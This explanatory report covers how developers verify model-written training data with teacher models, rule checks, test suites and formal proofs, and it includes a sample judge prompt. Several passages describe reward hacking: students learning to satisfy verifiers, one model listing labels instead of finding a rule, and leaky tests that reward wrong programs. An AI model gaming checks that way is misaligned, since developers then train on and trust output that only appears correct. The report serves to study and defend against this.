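# Using stronger teacher models and rule-based checks to verify training data: reliability, failures and cost

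## What an automated verifier does and how its errors are counted

When language models summarise a document, they often add statements that it does not contain. Developers who want to train a small model on such text need to know which statements the document supports. Checking each statement by hand is slow, so many developers give much of the work to an automated verifier, which accepts or rejects each statement. The verifier can be a program, another language model or a combination of the two. The small model being trained is the student, and the larger model that judges its statements is the teacher. The source is the material the student wrote from, such as a document, table, image or log.

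Verifiers sometimes accept unsound statements and sometimes reject sound ones. The harm a mistake does depends on how the developer uses the verdict and on how many of the statements were sound to begin with.

### From source to verdict

The student reads a source and writes text about it. A splitter, usually a language model with a fixed prompt, breaks the text into claims, each small enough to judge on its own. The verifier compares every claim with the source. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a fairly typical pipeline for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The pipeline checks each claim against short chunks of the source and then against the whole source, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. It flags the entire answer if it finds even one unfaithful claim.

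Developers use the verdicts in three ways. The simplest is filtering, where they add accepted claims to the training set and discard the rest. If the verifier rejects a supported claim, the developer loses one example, but if it accepts an unsupported claim, the student trains on that claim as if it were supported.

In labelling, the developer keeps every claim and attaches the verifier's verdict to it, for example to train a classifier that spots unsupported claims or to build pairs of a better and a worse answer. A wrong rejection does more harm here than losing the example would, because it stays in the data as a wrong label.

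Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdict as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual arrangement, in which the student writes several answers to one prompt, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training method compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The average is 0.25, so the two accepted answers lie 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the other six lie 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight receive the same reward, the student learns nothing from that prompt. Training adjusts the student in the same way whether or not the verdicts are right. Unlike a filter's mistakes, which stay fixed in a finished dataset, mistakes in the reward change what the student writes next. The student can learn to produce whatever the verifier accepts,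 which researchers call reward hacking.

### Where the method comes from

The words "teacher" and "student" come from knowledge distillation, whose history Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the original technique, a small network (the student) learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) assigned to each possible output. In 2016 Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush adapted it to text by training the student on whole sequences that the teacher had written. People now use "distillation" loosely for almost any training of a small model on a stronger model's output. Programmed checks come from weak supervision, which researchers at Stanford developed from 2016. Instead of labels, an expert writes labelling functions, which are short rules that each vote on an example or abstain. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from the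 pattern of agreement between them, then merges the votes into training labels.

Language models took over some of the judging in 2023. Lambert dates the change to the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because earlier models were too unreliable to supervise a data pipeline. That year, researchers began using GPT-4 to grade the answers of much smaller models, and *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT and a small LLaMA model to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Developers write a model judge's criteria in ordinary language, so they can adapt it to a new task by rewriting the prompt, whereas a labelling function would need new code.

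### Support is not truth

A claim is supported if the source states it or it follows from the source, whether or not the claim is true. When asked for a biography of Hibo Wardere, ChatGPT wrote that she had published a memoir called *Cut*. Google Books lists the memoir, but Wikipedia, the source in this case, did not mention it. The claim is true but unsupported, so a verifier that works properly rejects it. Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found evidence elsewhere on the web for three of them. Conversely, a claim that repeats an error in the source is supported but false.

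A verifier can have good reason to reject a true statement. If a student model is supposed to write from a source and adds something true that the source doesn't contain, it has probably drawn on memory, which will be wrong on other occasions. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave sixteen model configurations a short brief of map data about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim by origin (the brief or the model's training) and by correctness. A score for correctness alone cannot distinguish a model that uses the brief from one that ignores it and happens to be right.

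For other purposes the verifier should test whether an answer is true, and testing whether a reference supports it gives wrong verdicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets that pair a question with a short reference answer. A support criterion flags an answer if any claim in it goes beyond the reference. A truth criterion flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference or states a specific falsehood. Both criteria pass a bare correct answer, and both flag a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. Only the support criterion flags a correct answer with a true detail added. The team labelled 900 answers for truth by hand, and two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 on a shared subset of 300. Automated labellers that in effect tested support flagged many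 answers that the annotators had passed. For most pairings of judge and answering model, prompting the judge to assess truth brought its verdicts closer to the human ones. A developer therefore has to choose one criterion and give it to both the teacher and the people who check the teacher.

A claim can fail the support test because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. *LLMpedia* (2026) labels these cases "refuted" and "insufficient", and its prompt includes a hard rule that a lack of evidence never counts as refutation. Without that rule, a naive judge confuses the two and overcounts false claims. A filter can drop both kinds, but the distinction helps a developer see whether the student misreads its sources or adds claims they don't contain.

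The boundary between what follows from a source and what does not is not always clear. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives the example of a news item about Eugene, the American city that was awarded the 2021 athletics championships. The item adds that the 2007 championships in Osaka had also gone ahead without a bidding process. A summary stating that this was "not the first time" is supported, although the item never uses those words, because "also" implies it. The paper's definitions count knowledge of the language as part of the source, but not knowledge of the world. Sentences that follow only if the reader supplies an outside fact are therefore hard to classify. Professional fact-checkers have the same difficulty. Pairs of them who labelled the same biographies for Min and colleagues agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the text, and about 70%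 of their disagreements concerned claims whose support was debatable.

### Splitting text into claims

A single verdict on a whole paragraph is of little use when only part of the paragraph is correct. Min and colleagues therefore broke biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and scored each text by the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

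One of their examples is a sentence saying that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programmes. It splits into eight facts. Wikipedia supports four: that Garcia has appeared on television, that one of the programmes was *ASAP*, what *ASAP* stands for, and that it is a TV show. Wikipedia does not support the two facts that Garcia appeared in the other programmes. The annotators set aside the last two facts, that those programmes are TV shows, because they matter only if Garcia was in them. Judging the sentence as a whole would have meant either rejecting four supported facts or accepting two unsupported ones.

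Splitting a sentence into claims can damage a claim before any verifier checks it. The plainest case is a pronoun separated from the name it refers to. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that joins two facts about Albert Einstein with "and", his publication of special relativity in 1905 and his 1921 Nobel Prize in physics. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He" and doesn't identify the person, so nobody can check it on its own. A test that only checks whether every name in the sentence appears somewhere in the output will miss this fault, because "Albert Einstein" is still in the first claim. The system has to examine each claim separately, and then it restores the missing name.

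A name alone does not always identify the person in a claim. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss the claim "She was a medallist", taken from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Even with her name restored, evidence about another Ann Jansson could make the claim look supported. They recommend adding only "the Swedish footballer", because each further detail is something else the source must confirm. To test this risk, they generated evidence that supported a claim's core fact but omitted a detail added in rewriting. They estimated that rewriting creates this problem in about 6% of claims. Confusion between namesakes should be rarer when the source is one fixed document than when a system searches the whole web, but a personnel file or court record can easily contain two people with the same name.

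Lost conditions are harder to notice because the damaged claim still reads as a complete sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A splitter designed to produce minimal facts shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million". A teacher that compares the short version with the full statement may accept it, and the student then trains on a figure without the conditions that made it right. Negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may" also need to be preserved when a claim is split. *TriQua* keeps the core fact and attaches its conditions as separate labelled parts, so that a verifier can mark the year as wrong and the population as right.

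*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four methods of splitting Microsoft Copilot's answers into claims, and found that between 89.1% and 99.2% of the extracted claims followed from the original sentence and its context. VeriScore had the highest figure, 99.2%, but left the most out, covering 56% of the checkable information. DnD had the lowest, 89.1%, but covered 92%. The paper's own method, Claimify, reached 99.0% and covered 88%. Liu and colleagues used a newer model to do the splitting, and all three methods they compared exceeded 99% on biographies. On longer and more abstract texts, a method that forces everything into subject, relation and object fell to between 91% and 93%. Even at 99%, a batch of 10,000 claims would contain about 100 that misstate what the student wrote.

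There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could yield the further claim that California exists. Finer splitting doesn't reliably improve the verdicts either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it judged the pieces instead of the whole claim, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results are similar for short claims that come with their evidence. Their larger model had an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged such claims whole and 85.9 with the best splitting method, and for a smaller model the scores were 87.6 and 83.5 (F1 runs to 100 and penalises both kinds of mistake). Splitting made the verdicts too strict, because one doubtful piece was enough to reject the whole claim. Splitting is worthwhile for long answers, where a developer wants to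 keep the good parts, but a sentence that already says one thing can go to the verifier as it is.

### False accepts, false rejects and purity

Suppose a student model has written 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are supported. The base rate, the share supported before any checking, is 80%. A teacher model checks every claim and accepts 95% of the supported ones and 40% of the unsupported ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
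|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Unsupported | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The false accept rate is the share of unsupported claims that the teacher accepts, here 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. The false reject rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects, here 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. Purity is the share of accepted claims that are supported, here 7,600 out of 8,400, or 90.5%.

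Most papers call these mistakes false positives and false negatives, which can be confusing because researchers disagree about what counts as positive. In two papers published within weeks of each other, "false positive" refers to opposite errors. Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, while Valjakka and colleagues, who are looking for hallucinations, use it for a good answer that the verifier flags.

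The table also shows how the verifier's errors affect the three uses of its verdicts. A developer who uses them to filter keeps 8,400 claims, of which 800 are unsupported. A developer who uses them as labels keeps all 10,000 claims, but 1,200 have the wrong label, and a quarter of the claims labelled "unsupported" are supported. In reinforcement learning, a supported claim earns an average reward of 0.95 and an unsupported one still earns 0.40.

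The formula for purity comes straight from the table. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the false reject rate and *a* for the false accept rate. Out of *N* claims, *bN* are supported and the verifier accepts a share (1 − *r*) of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are unsupported and it accepts a share *a*. Divide the good accepted claims by all the accepted claims, and *N* cancels:

purity = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*a*]

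With the figures above, purity is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or 90.5%. In terms of odds, there are four supported claims for every unsupported one before checking. The teacher is 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375 times as likely to accept a supported claim as an unsupported one, so after checking the odds are 4 × 2.375, or 9.5 to 1. Only the multiplier depends on the teacher, since the starting odds are set by the student's output. Much of the 90.5% therefore comes from the student, and a filter that accepted everything would have a purity of 80%.

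With the same teacher and different students, the results look like this:

| Base rate | Claims accepted out of 10,000 | Unsupported among them | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,225 | 200 | 97.8% |
| 80% | 8,400 | 800 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 6,750 | 2,000 | 70.4% |
| 20% | 5,100 | 3,200 | 37.3% |

A developer can therefore learn little about one project from another's purity figure unless the base rate is reported with it. The two error rates apply better to other projects, but they still depend on what kind of mistakes the student makes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a verifier with no answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The table holds the error rates fixed, so it probably overstates how well the teacher performs in the top rows, where the student is good and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

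When most claims are sound, false accepts affect purity far more than false rejects do. If the teacher in the example stopped rejecting supported claims, purity would rise only from 90.5% to 90.9%. With the false reject rate unchanged, halving the false accept rate to 20% would raise purity to 95%, and reaching 99% would require a false accept rate of at most about 3.8%, or 77 of the 2,000 unsupported claims.

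A false accept rate of 40% is plausible. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model used to verify answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On the same problems, a rule check, which is ordinary code that compares the answer with a key, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. At a base rate of 80%, those figures would give a purity of 90.9% for the model and 100% for the code. Matching an answer against a key is a narrower job than deciding whether a document supports a sentence.

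Developers who train on whole sentences or answers, instead of single claims, need a further calculation. *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts about five claims per summary sentence in two datasets, and treats a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every claim. If claims, and the teacher's verdicts on them, are independent of each other, only 33% of the student's five-claim sentences are fully supported (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). The teacher passes 77% of those, and 61% of all the sentences it passes are fully supported, compared with 90.5% for single claims. Independence is too pessimistic an assumption about the student, though. If ChatGPT's errors in the biographies had fallen at random, nearly nine sentences in ten would have mixed supported and unsupported facts, but only 40% did. Unsupported claims cluster in the same sentences, which leaves more sentences fully supported,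 so the true figure is probably well above 61%. A developer can measure it only by having people label a sample of whole sentences.

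## Checks a program can run

A developer can check many things about training data with ordinary code before paying for a teacher model to read it. A rule check costs almost nothing to run, and it gives the same result every time, so people can debug it like any other program. But a rule that gets one kind of claim wrong will get every claim of that kind wrong.

Rule checks differ in how much of a claim they test. The weakest confirm only that the output has the right format, and the strongest prove that a property holds for every possible input.

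### Format, schema and range

A format check tests whether a file parses, whether the required fields are present and whether a percentage lies between 0 and 100. Passing shows that the next program can read the output, but doesn't show that the output is right. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked models to translate written rules about who may do what in an organisation into Cedar, a language for access policies. Across 375 test scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. However, only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed a full set of checks on what the policy allowed.

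A schema adds rules for what each field should contain. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors that such rules encounter in records like the Austrian Post's address data. A rule that requires four digits in a postcode catches "A-1220", and a list of placeholders catches "Unknown" in the street field. A first name in the surname field passes because first names and surnames are both plausible strings. To catch a valid postcode paired with the wrong city, a rule needs a table of valid pairs, since postcode 4232 covers nine municipalities and Vienna has 23 postcodes.

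Schema rules can also reject good records. In one of Glock and colleagues' illustrations, a rule treats a capital letter followed by lower-case letters as an error in a first name, so it flags Hans and Anna. Another rule has its condition reversed and requires the street to be "Unknown", so it flags real streets and passes the placeholders.

### Quotations, numbers, names and citations

The simplest content check searches the source for the words that the student put in quotation marks. The program first standardizes spacing and quotation mark styles. An exact match then proves that the source contains those words, but it doesn't show who said them or what surrounds them. For example, the quotation "the drug is effective" exactly matches part of a report that states "There is no evidence that the drug is effective".

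Exact matching also rejects genuine quotations when a scanned page contains a misread letter or a word broken across two lines. Fuzzy matching tolerates these small differences, but it can also miss differences that change the meaning. "The drug is not approved" and "the drug is now approved" differ in one character out of 24, so a matcher that requires 90% similarity treats them as the same.

To check numbers and dates, the program first converts them to a common form, so that "£12m", "12 million pounds" and "£12,000,000" become one value. A match proves that the value appears somewhere in the source, but it may measure something different there. Conversion can fail where conventions differ. In much of Europe 3,14 means 3.14, but a program that deletes commas reads it as 314. The date 03/04/2025 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. A source can also support a number that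 doesn't appear in it. If two factories are listed as employing 300 and 180 people, they employ 480 in total, but a search for 480 finds nothing.

Looking up a name proves that the source mentions someone or something by that name. The lookup rejects a supported claim that uses another form of the name, such as "the Fed" for the Federal Reserve, unless the developer lists the alternatives. If the lookup tolerates small spelling differences, it may accept the wrong name. The Austrian cities Linz and Lienz differ by one letter, and Glock and colleagues mention confusion between them as a cause of failed deliveries.

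A program can check whether a citation resolves, meaning that its identifier leads to a real document or passage. It can also compare the title, authors and year with the publisher's record, which exposes many invented references. Both checks will pass a real paper even if it doesn't support the claim. A web address that fails to resolve is only weak evidence of an invented source, because pages move and servers time out. Checks on references to numbered passages in the supplied source are more dependable because the program has the whole list. If the source has 12 passages, a citation of passage 14 is wrong.

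### When every part matches and the claim is false

Suppose the source is one sentence from a business report:

> Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory to Brandt Mills for £12 million in March 2024.

The student writes:

> Brandt Mills sold its Leeds factory to Harlow Textiles for £12 million in March 2024.

The claim reverses the buyer and the seller, but it passes every lookup because the names Harlow Textiles, Brandt Mills and Leeds, the price and the date all appear in the source.

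Measuring how closely the whole sentence resembles the source doesn't solve the problem. The table compares the false claim with a true one that uses different wording. The last column gives the largest number of words that a sentence shares with the source in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Claim | Supported? | Words also in the source | Words in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt Mills sold its Leeds factory to Harlow Textiles for £12 million in March 2024 | No | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
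| Brandt Mills bought the Leeds factory of Harlow Textiles for £12 million in March 2024 | Yes | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The false claim scores higher on both measures, so no threshold accepts the true claim and rejects the false one.

The lookups fail because they search for each part separately. If the source were a table of sales with seller and buyer columns, and the student filled in the same fields, code could compare them one by one and find the error. Rule checks are therefore much stronger on tables, logs and databases than on prose. With prose, a person or a model must first work out who did what to whom, and any mistake in that step carries over into the check.

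### Comparing an answer with a key

Mathematics problems and many exam questions have known answers. The checker extracts the student's final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. A match proves that the two are equal under the checker's definition of equality.

A solution whose answer matches the key can still contain faulty reasoning. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that a GPT-family model audited 105 solutions to difficult science questions, all of which a verification system had already certified. In 25 of them, the final answer matched the key but the model rejected the reasoning. The model saw only an abridged version of each solution and no person checked its verdicts, so the figure is rough. The key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set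 of programming problems.

Answer checkers accept few wrong answers, and their usual error is rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value, for example by adding a space or a full stop. Xin then tested whether four configurations of common checkers accepted each rewrite as equal to the original. Any rejection of a rewrite was a mistake, so the audit needed no human labels. The audit also included answers that were wrong by exactly one.

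| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict | Off-by-one answers accepted when the key is 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows are settings of the same library, but they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's wrong rejections. For instance, it accepted "½" written as a formula but rejected the same formula followed by a full stop. A developer can remove most of these errors by stripping stray characters before the comparison.

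The SymPy cascade compares the answers as text, then as numbers and finally as algebra. It accepted every equivalent rewrite it compared, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A developer who records those failures as rejections will look for a fault in the comparison, which the program never reached. The cascade's wrong acceptances come from its numerical tolerance of one part in 10,000, which lets 10,001 pass as 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was smaller, so tests that use only small numbers would miss this problem.

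Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so even the 95.2% overstates reliability. For example, the string normaliser rejects every fraction that is not in lowest terms, but Xin did not count this against it. Math-Verify's default setting accepted every answer in scientific notation, while its plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none. Such differences are easy to overlook because the checkers' documentation does not mention them.

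Students do not produce these rewrites in equal numbers, so Xin's percentages don't predict how many good answers a project will lose. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used answers from a small model, which attempted each of more than 250,000 problems four times. A rule checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models marked the rejected answers again, and the team counted an answer as right only if both marked it right. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found one error.

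When the checker rejected correct answers, the most common cause was words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. It rejected "odd" where the key had "any odd number of participants", 18.8 where the key had 18.8°, and a list of points that was in a different order from the key's. Some cases are debatable. For example, if the key is 1.27%, an answer of 1.3% is correct only if the question allows rounding.

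The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, which is easily confused with the false reject rate, the share of right answers that were rejected. The small model wrote about a million answers. If most of the answers the checker accepted were right, its false reject rate was around 10%, which fits the range Huang and colleagues found.

### Running tests and proving properties

When the student writes a program, the verifier can run it, so differences in wording and layout no longer matter. Passing the tests proves that the program gives the expected results on the inputs tried, but developers want it to be correct on all inputs. Passing is therefore a proxy, which is easier to check than correctness and usually accompanies it. Proxy checks tend to accept bad work, whereas answer matching tends to reject good work. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models were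 supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. After training, one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding a rule.

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version adds about 105 more tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

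The extra tests also have faults, so a program that fails them is not necessarily wrong. During a training run, 2,821 programs earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all of them and confirmed 47.6% as wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. A developer who trusted the longer test suite would therefore count about twice as many wrong programs as there are. Zhang's first estimate was 68.8%, which he lowered twice as the audit identified more faults in the tests.

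Weak tests are concentrated in a minority of exercises, which makes them easier to find. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and found 77 exercises out of 250 where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those 77, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Tests for larger programming tasks also accept some wrong answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 bug fixes from a published training set. All had passed their tests but differed in wording from the reference fix. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, though many of the differences were harmless, such as the order of a list. No person labelled the fixes. A model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the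 873 fixes to be wrong, and estimates from further model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can cause correct ones to be rejected. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close the gaps in existing ones, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. A developer can screen out many bad tests by running each new test on a known correct solution and discarding the test if that solution fails.

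Checkers that run code and compare its output can do much better than this. In a 1,200-case audit reported in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a calibrated output checker accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones. The cases had validity labels fixed in advance, and a student model in training may make mistakes that such cases don't include.

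Formal checks are more thorough than tests because they cover every possible input. *RAISE* uses a solver, a program that decides whether any input can violate a logical condition, to compare each policy with a list of generated checks. A ceiling check forbids access beyond some limit, a floor check requires certain access, and a liveness check requires that at least one legitimate request succeeds. Ceiling checks alone are not enough because a policy that refuses everyone would pass them all.

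One requirement in the dataset allows finance managers to issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the request comes from the corporate network. A natural policy for this has two permissions, one for approved invoices during business hours and one for managers on the corporate network. The policy is valid Cedar, but the second permission omits the business-hours condition, so a manager on the network can issue a payment at midnight. The policy passes four of the scenario's five checks and fails the one that forbids payments outside business hours.

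A system built on a language model generated those five checks from the written requirement. If the system had left out the check about business hours, the solver would have certified the faulty policy, because the solver proves only that a policy satisfies the checks. Zhou and colleagues had a model and people review whether the checks matched the requirement, but only for a sample of scenarios. They also point out that the same system produced the checks for training and for the final test. If it misread an ambiguous requirement, a student model could learn the misreading and score well on the test by repeating it.

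Checking mathematical proofs leaves the same gap. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. The code around Lean also needs testing. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that also checks that the student model has not altered the statement and has used only permitted axioms. In 15 test cases, some legitimate and some designed to get around the rules, the verifier made one wrong rejection and missed one redefinition of notation.

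### Which checks may reject on their own

A rule check should reject claims on its own only if supported claims almost never fail it. How rarely they must fail depends on the share of claims that are supported. In the batch of 10,000 claims, that share is 80%, so for nine in ten rejections to be right, a check must be 36 times as likely to reject an unsupported claim as a supported one.

A quotation search that rejected 36% of unsupported claims and 1% of supported ones would remove 720 unsupported claims and 80 supported ones, which just meets the standard. A name lookup that rejected 25% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones would remove 500 unsupported claims and 400 supported ones, so it should only flag claims for the teacher or a person to examine. The standard is harder to meet with a better student, because fewer of its claims are unsupported. If 95% of claims are supported,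 the check must be 171 times as likely to reject an unsupported claim as a supported one.

Developers can choose a threshold other than nine in ten. Those who use the verdicts only to filter data can accept a lower threshold than those who use them as labels or rewards. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Check | Reject on failure | Flag on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | The file does not parse, or a value is impossible | A value is unusual or looks like a placeholder |
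| Quotation | The quoted words are absent from a clean digital text | The source is a scan, or the match is close but inexact |
| Number or date | The value differs from the matching cell of a table | The value is absent from prose and may be a calculation |
| Name | An identifier is missing from a complete list | A name is missing and may have another form |
| Citation | The passage number does not exist in the source | A web address does not load |
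| Known answer | The answer is a single letter or whole number and differs from the key | The answer contains words, units or a formula |
| Tests and proofs | The program fails a test that a correct solution passes, or the proof does not compile | The program fails a test that nobody has run on a correct solution |

Code can accept a claim on its own when it has compared every field with a structured source or a reliable key. A claim about prose still needs a reader even after it passes every lookup, as the sale of the Leeds factory shows.

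Each rule needs testing before it can reject anything. Glock and colleagues use a language model to write rules, and keep a rule only if it runs, gives correct verdicts, works on more than the record that prompted it and does not duplicate another rule. Xin's method also works for claims. A developer can take claims that people have labelled as supported, change their spacing, units or date format, and count how many the rule rejects. The developer can then change a figure or swap two names in the same claims and count how many of the false versions the rule accepts. The log should record crashes separately from rejections. It should also record the checker's version and settings, because a change of settings alone moved Math-Verify from 53.8% to 79.9%.

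## Setting up the teacher model as judge

In most projects, the teacher judges the claims that rule checks can't settle. How often it errs depends on which model is used, what the developer shows it, and which verdicts it is allowed to give.

### A sample prompt

A prompt for checking one claim might read:

> Decide whether the source supports the claim. Use only the source, and ignore anything else you know about the subject.
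>
> **Quote:** Copy, word for word, the part of the source most relevant to the claim. If there is none, write "none".
>
> **Comparison:** In one or two sentences, compare the source with the claim. Check who did what to whom, as well as numbers, dates, negations and conditions.
>
> **Verdict:** Choose one.
> - SUPPORTED: the source states every part of the claim, or every part follows from it.
> - CONTRADICTED: the source conflicts with at least one part.
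> - NOT STATED: nothing conflicts, but at least one part is missing from the source.
> - CANNOT TELL: the source is unreadable or cut off, or it is unclear whom or what the claim is about.

The source and the claim follow. For the claim that Brandt Mills sold its Leeds factory to Harlow Textiles, a good output would be:

> **Quote:** Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory to Brandt Mills
>
> **Comparison:** In the source Harlow is the seller and Brandt the buyer. The claim reverses them.
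>
> **Verdict:** CONTRADICTED

A program then searches the source for the quote. It accepts a claim only if the quote is there and the verdict is SUPPORTED.

### What the judge sees

The judge needs both the claim and the source, because without the source it relies on memory. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, removed the reference text from 40 answers to questions about common misconceptions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 fell to between 55% and 75%, whereas both scored about 97% on the full set of 400 answers with the reference included.

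Judges sometimes reach a verdict even when the text they are given doesn't contain enough evidence for one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several models 300 real-world claims with evidence that fact-checkers had collected. In one condition, they replaced all the evidence with passages about other claims, and the systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. A few of these passages may have been relevant by chance, so some of the verdicts may have been justified. Developers can run a similar test at little cost by pairing claims with the wrong source and counting how many the teacher accepts.

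If the student was answering a question, the judge should see the question too. An answer about the right dose for a pregnant patient may never mention pregnancy, because the question already did. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers against clinical guidelines, includes the question in the judge prompt as context but instructs the judge not to treat it as evidence.

It is better not to show the judge the student's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. On one set of factual questions, where 35.6% of the answers were right, adding the reasoning raised GPT-4o's false accept rate from 32% to 38%, and that of a smaller model, GLM4-Z1-32B, from 23% to 75%. A fluent argument for a wrong answer seems to persuade judges more often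 than it helps them find the mistake.

### Which verdicts to offer

A filter needs only two verdicts, and judges use some of the extra ones badly.

A judge model that is allowed to answer "not enough information" can choose that verdict too often. Pavlíček and colleagues had models label 300 claims as supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. "Not enough information" was the right answer for 45 claims, but a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters chose it 93 times and the 27-billion version chose it 151 times. As a result, the larger model recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, against 72 for the smaller one. Used as a filter, the larger model would have discarded more than half of the good data. The smaller model also recognised only 7 of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and the larger one recognised only 1.

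"Partly supported" can mean either that the source backs only some of what the answer says, or that the answer is correct but leaves out part of the source. Zhang's labels use the second meaning. When GPT-4.1 listed an answer's claims and checked each one, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers in one dataset, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. When it instead listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer, it recognised 87%.

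However, that is an improvement only if omissions matter. One incomplete answer said the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment on 6 December 1865, but left out the reference's information about the amendment's passage. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and marked this one as supported, along with eight others that the dataset counted as partial. Measured against those labels, checking the answer's own claims was the best method by a small margin, and checking the reference's claims was the worst. A developer who filters single claims for support doesn't need a "partly supported" label, because the splitter should have divided any claim that is only half supported.

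Finer categories of error are even harder to identify. In *InFi-Check* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right type for 82% of the errors that brought in outside information, but for only 27% of those that linked two statements wrongly. It also recognised just 54% of the claims that contained no error. That model is old, but a developer who wants such categories should still test them separately from the accept or reject decision.

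### A quote and reasoning before the verdict

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't influence it and may merely justify it. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* therefore has the judge reason before giving a verdict. If a claim is faulty, the judge also decides whether it overstates something in the quote or adds something new before naming the type of fault.

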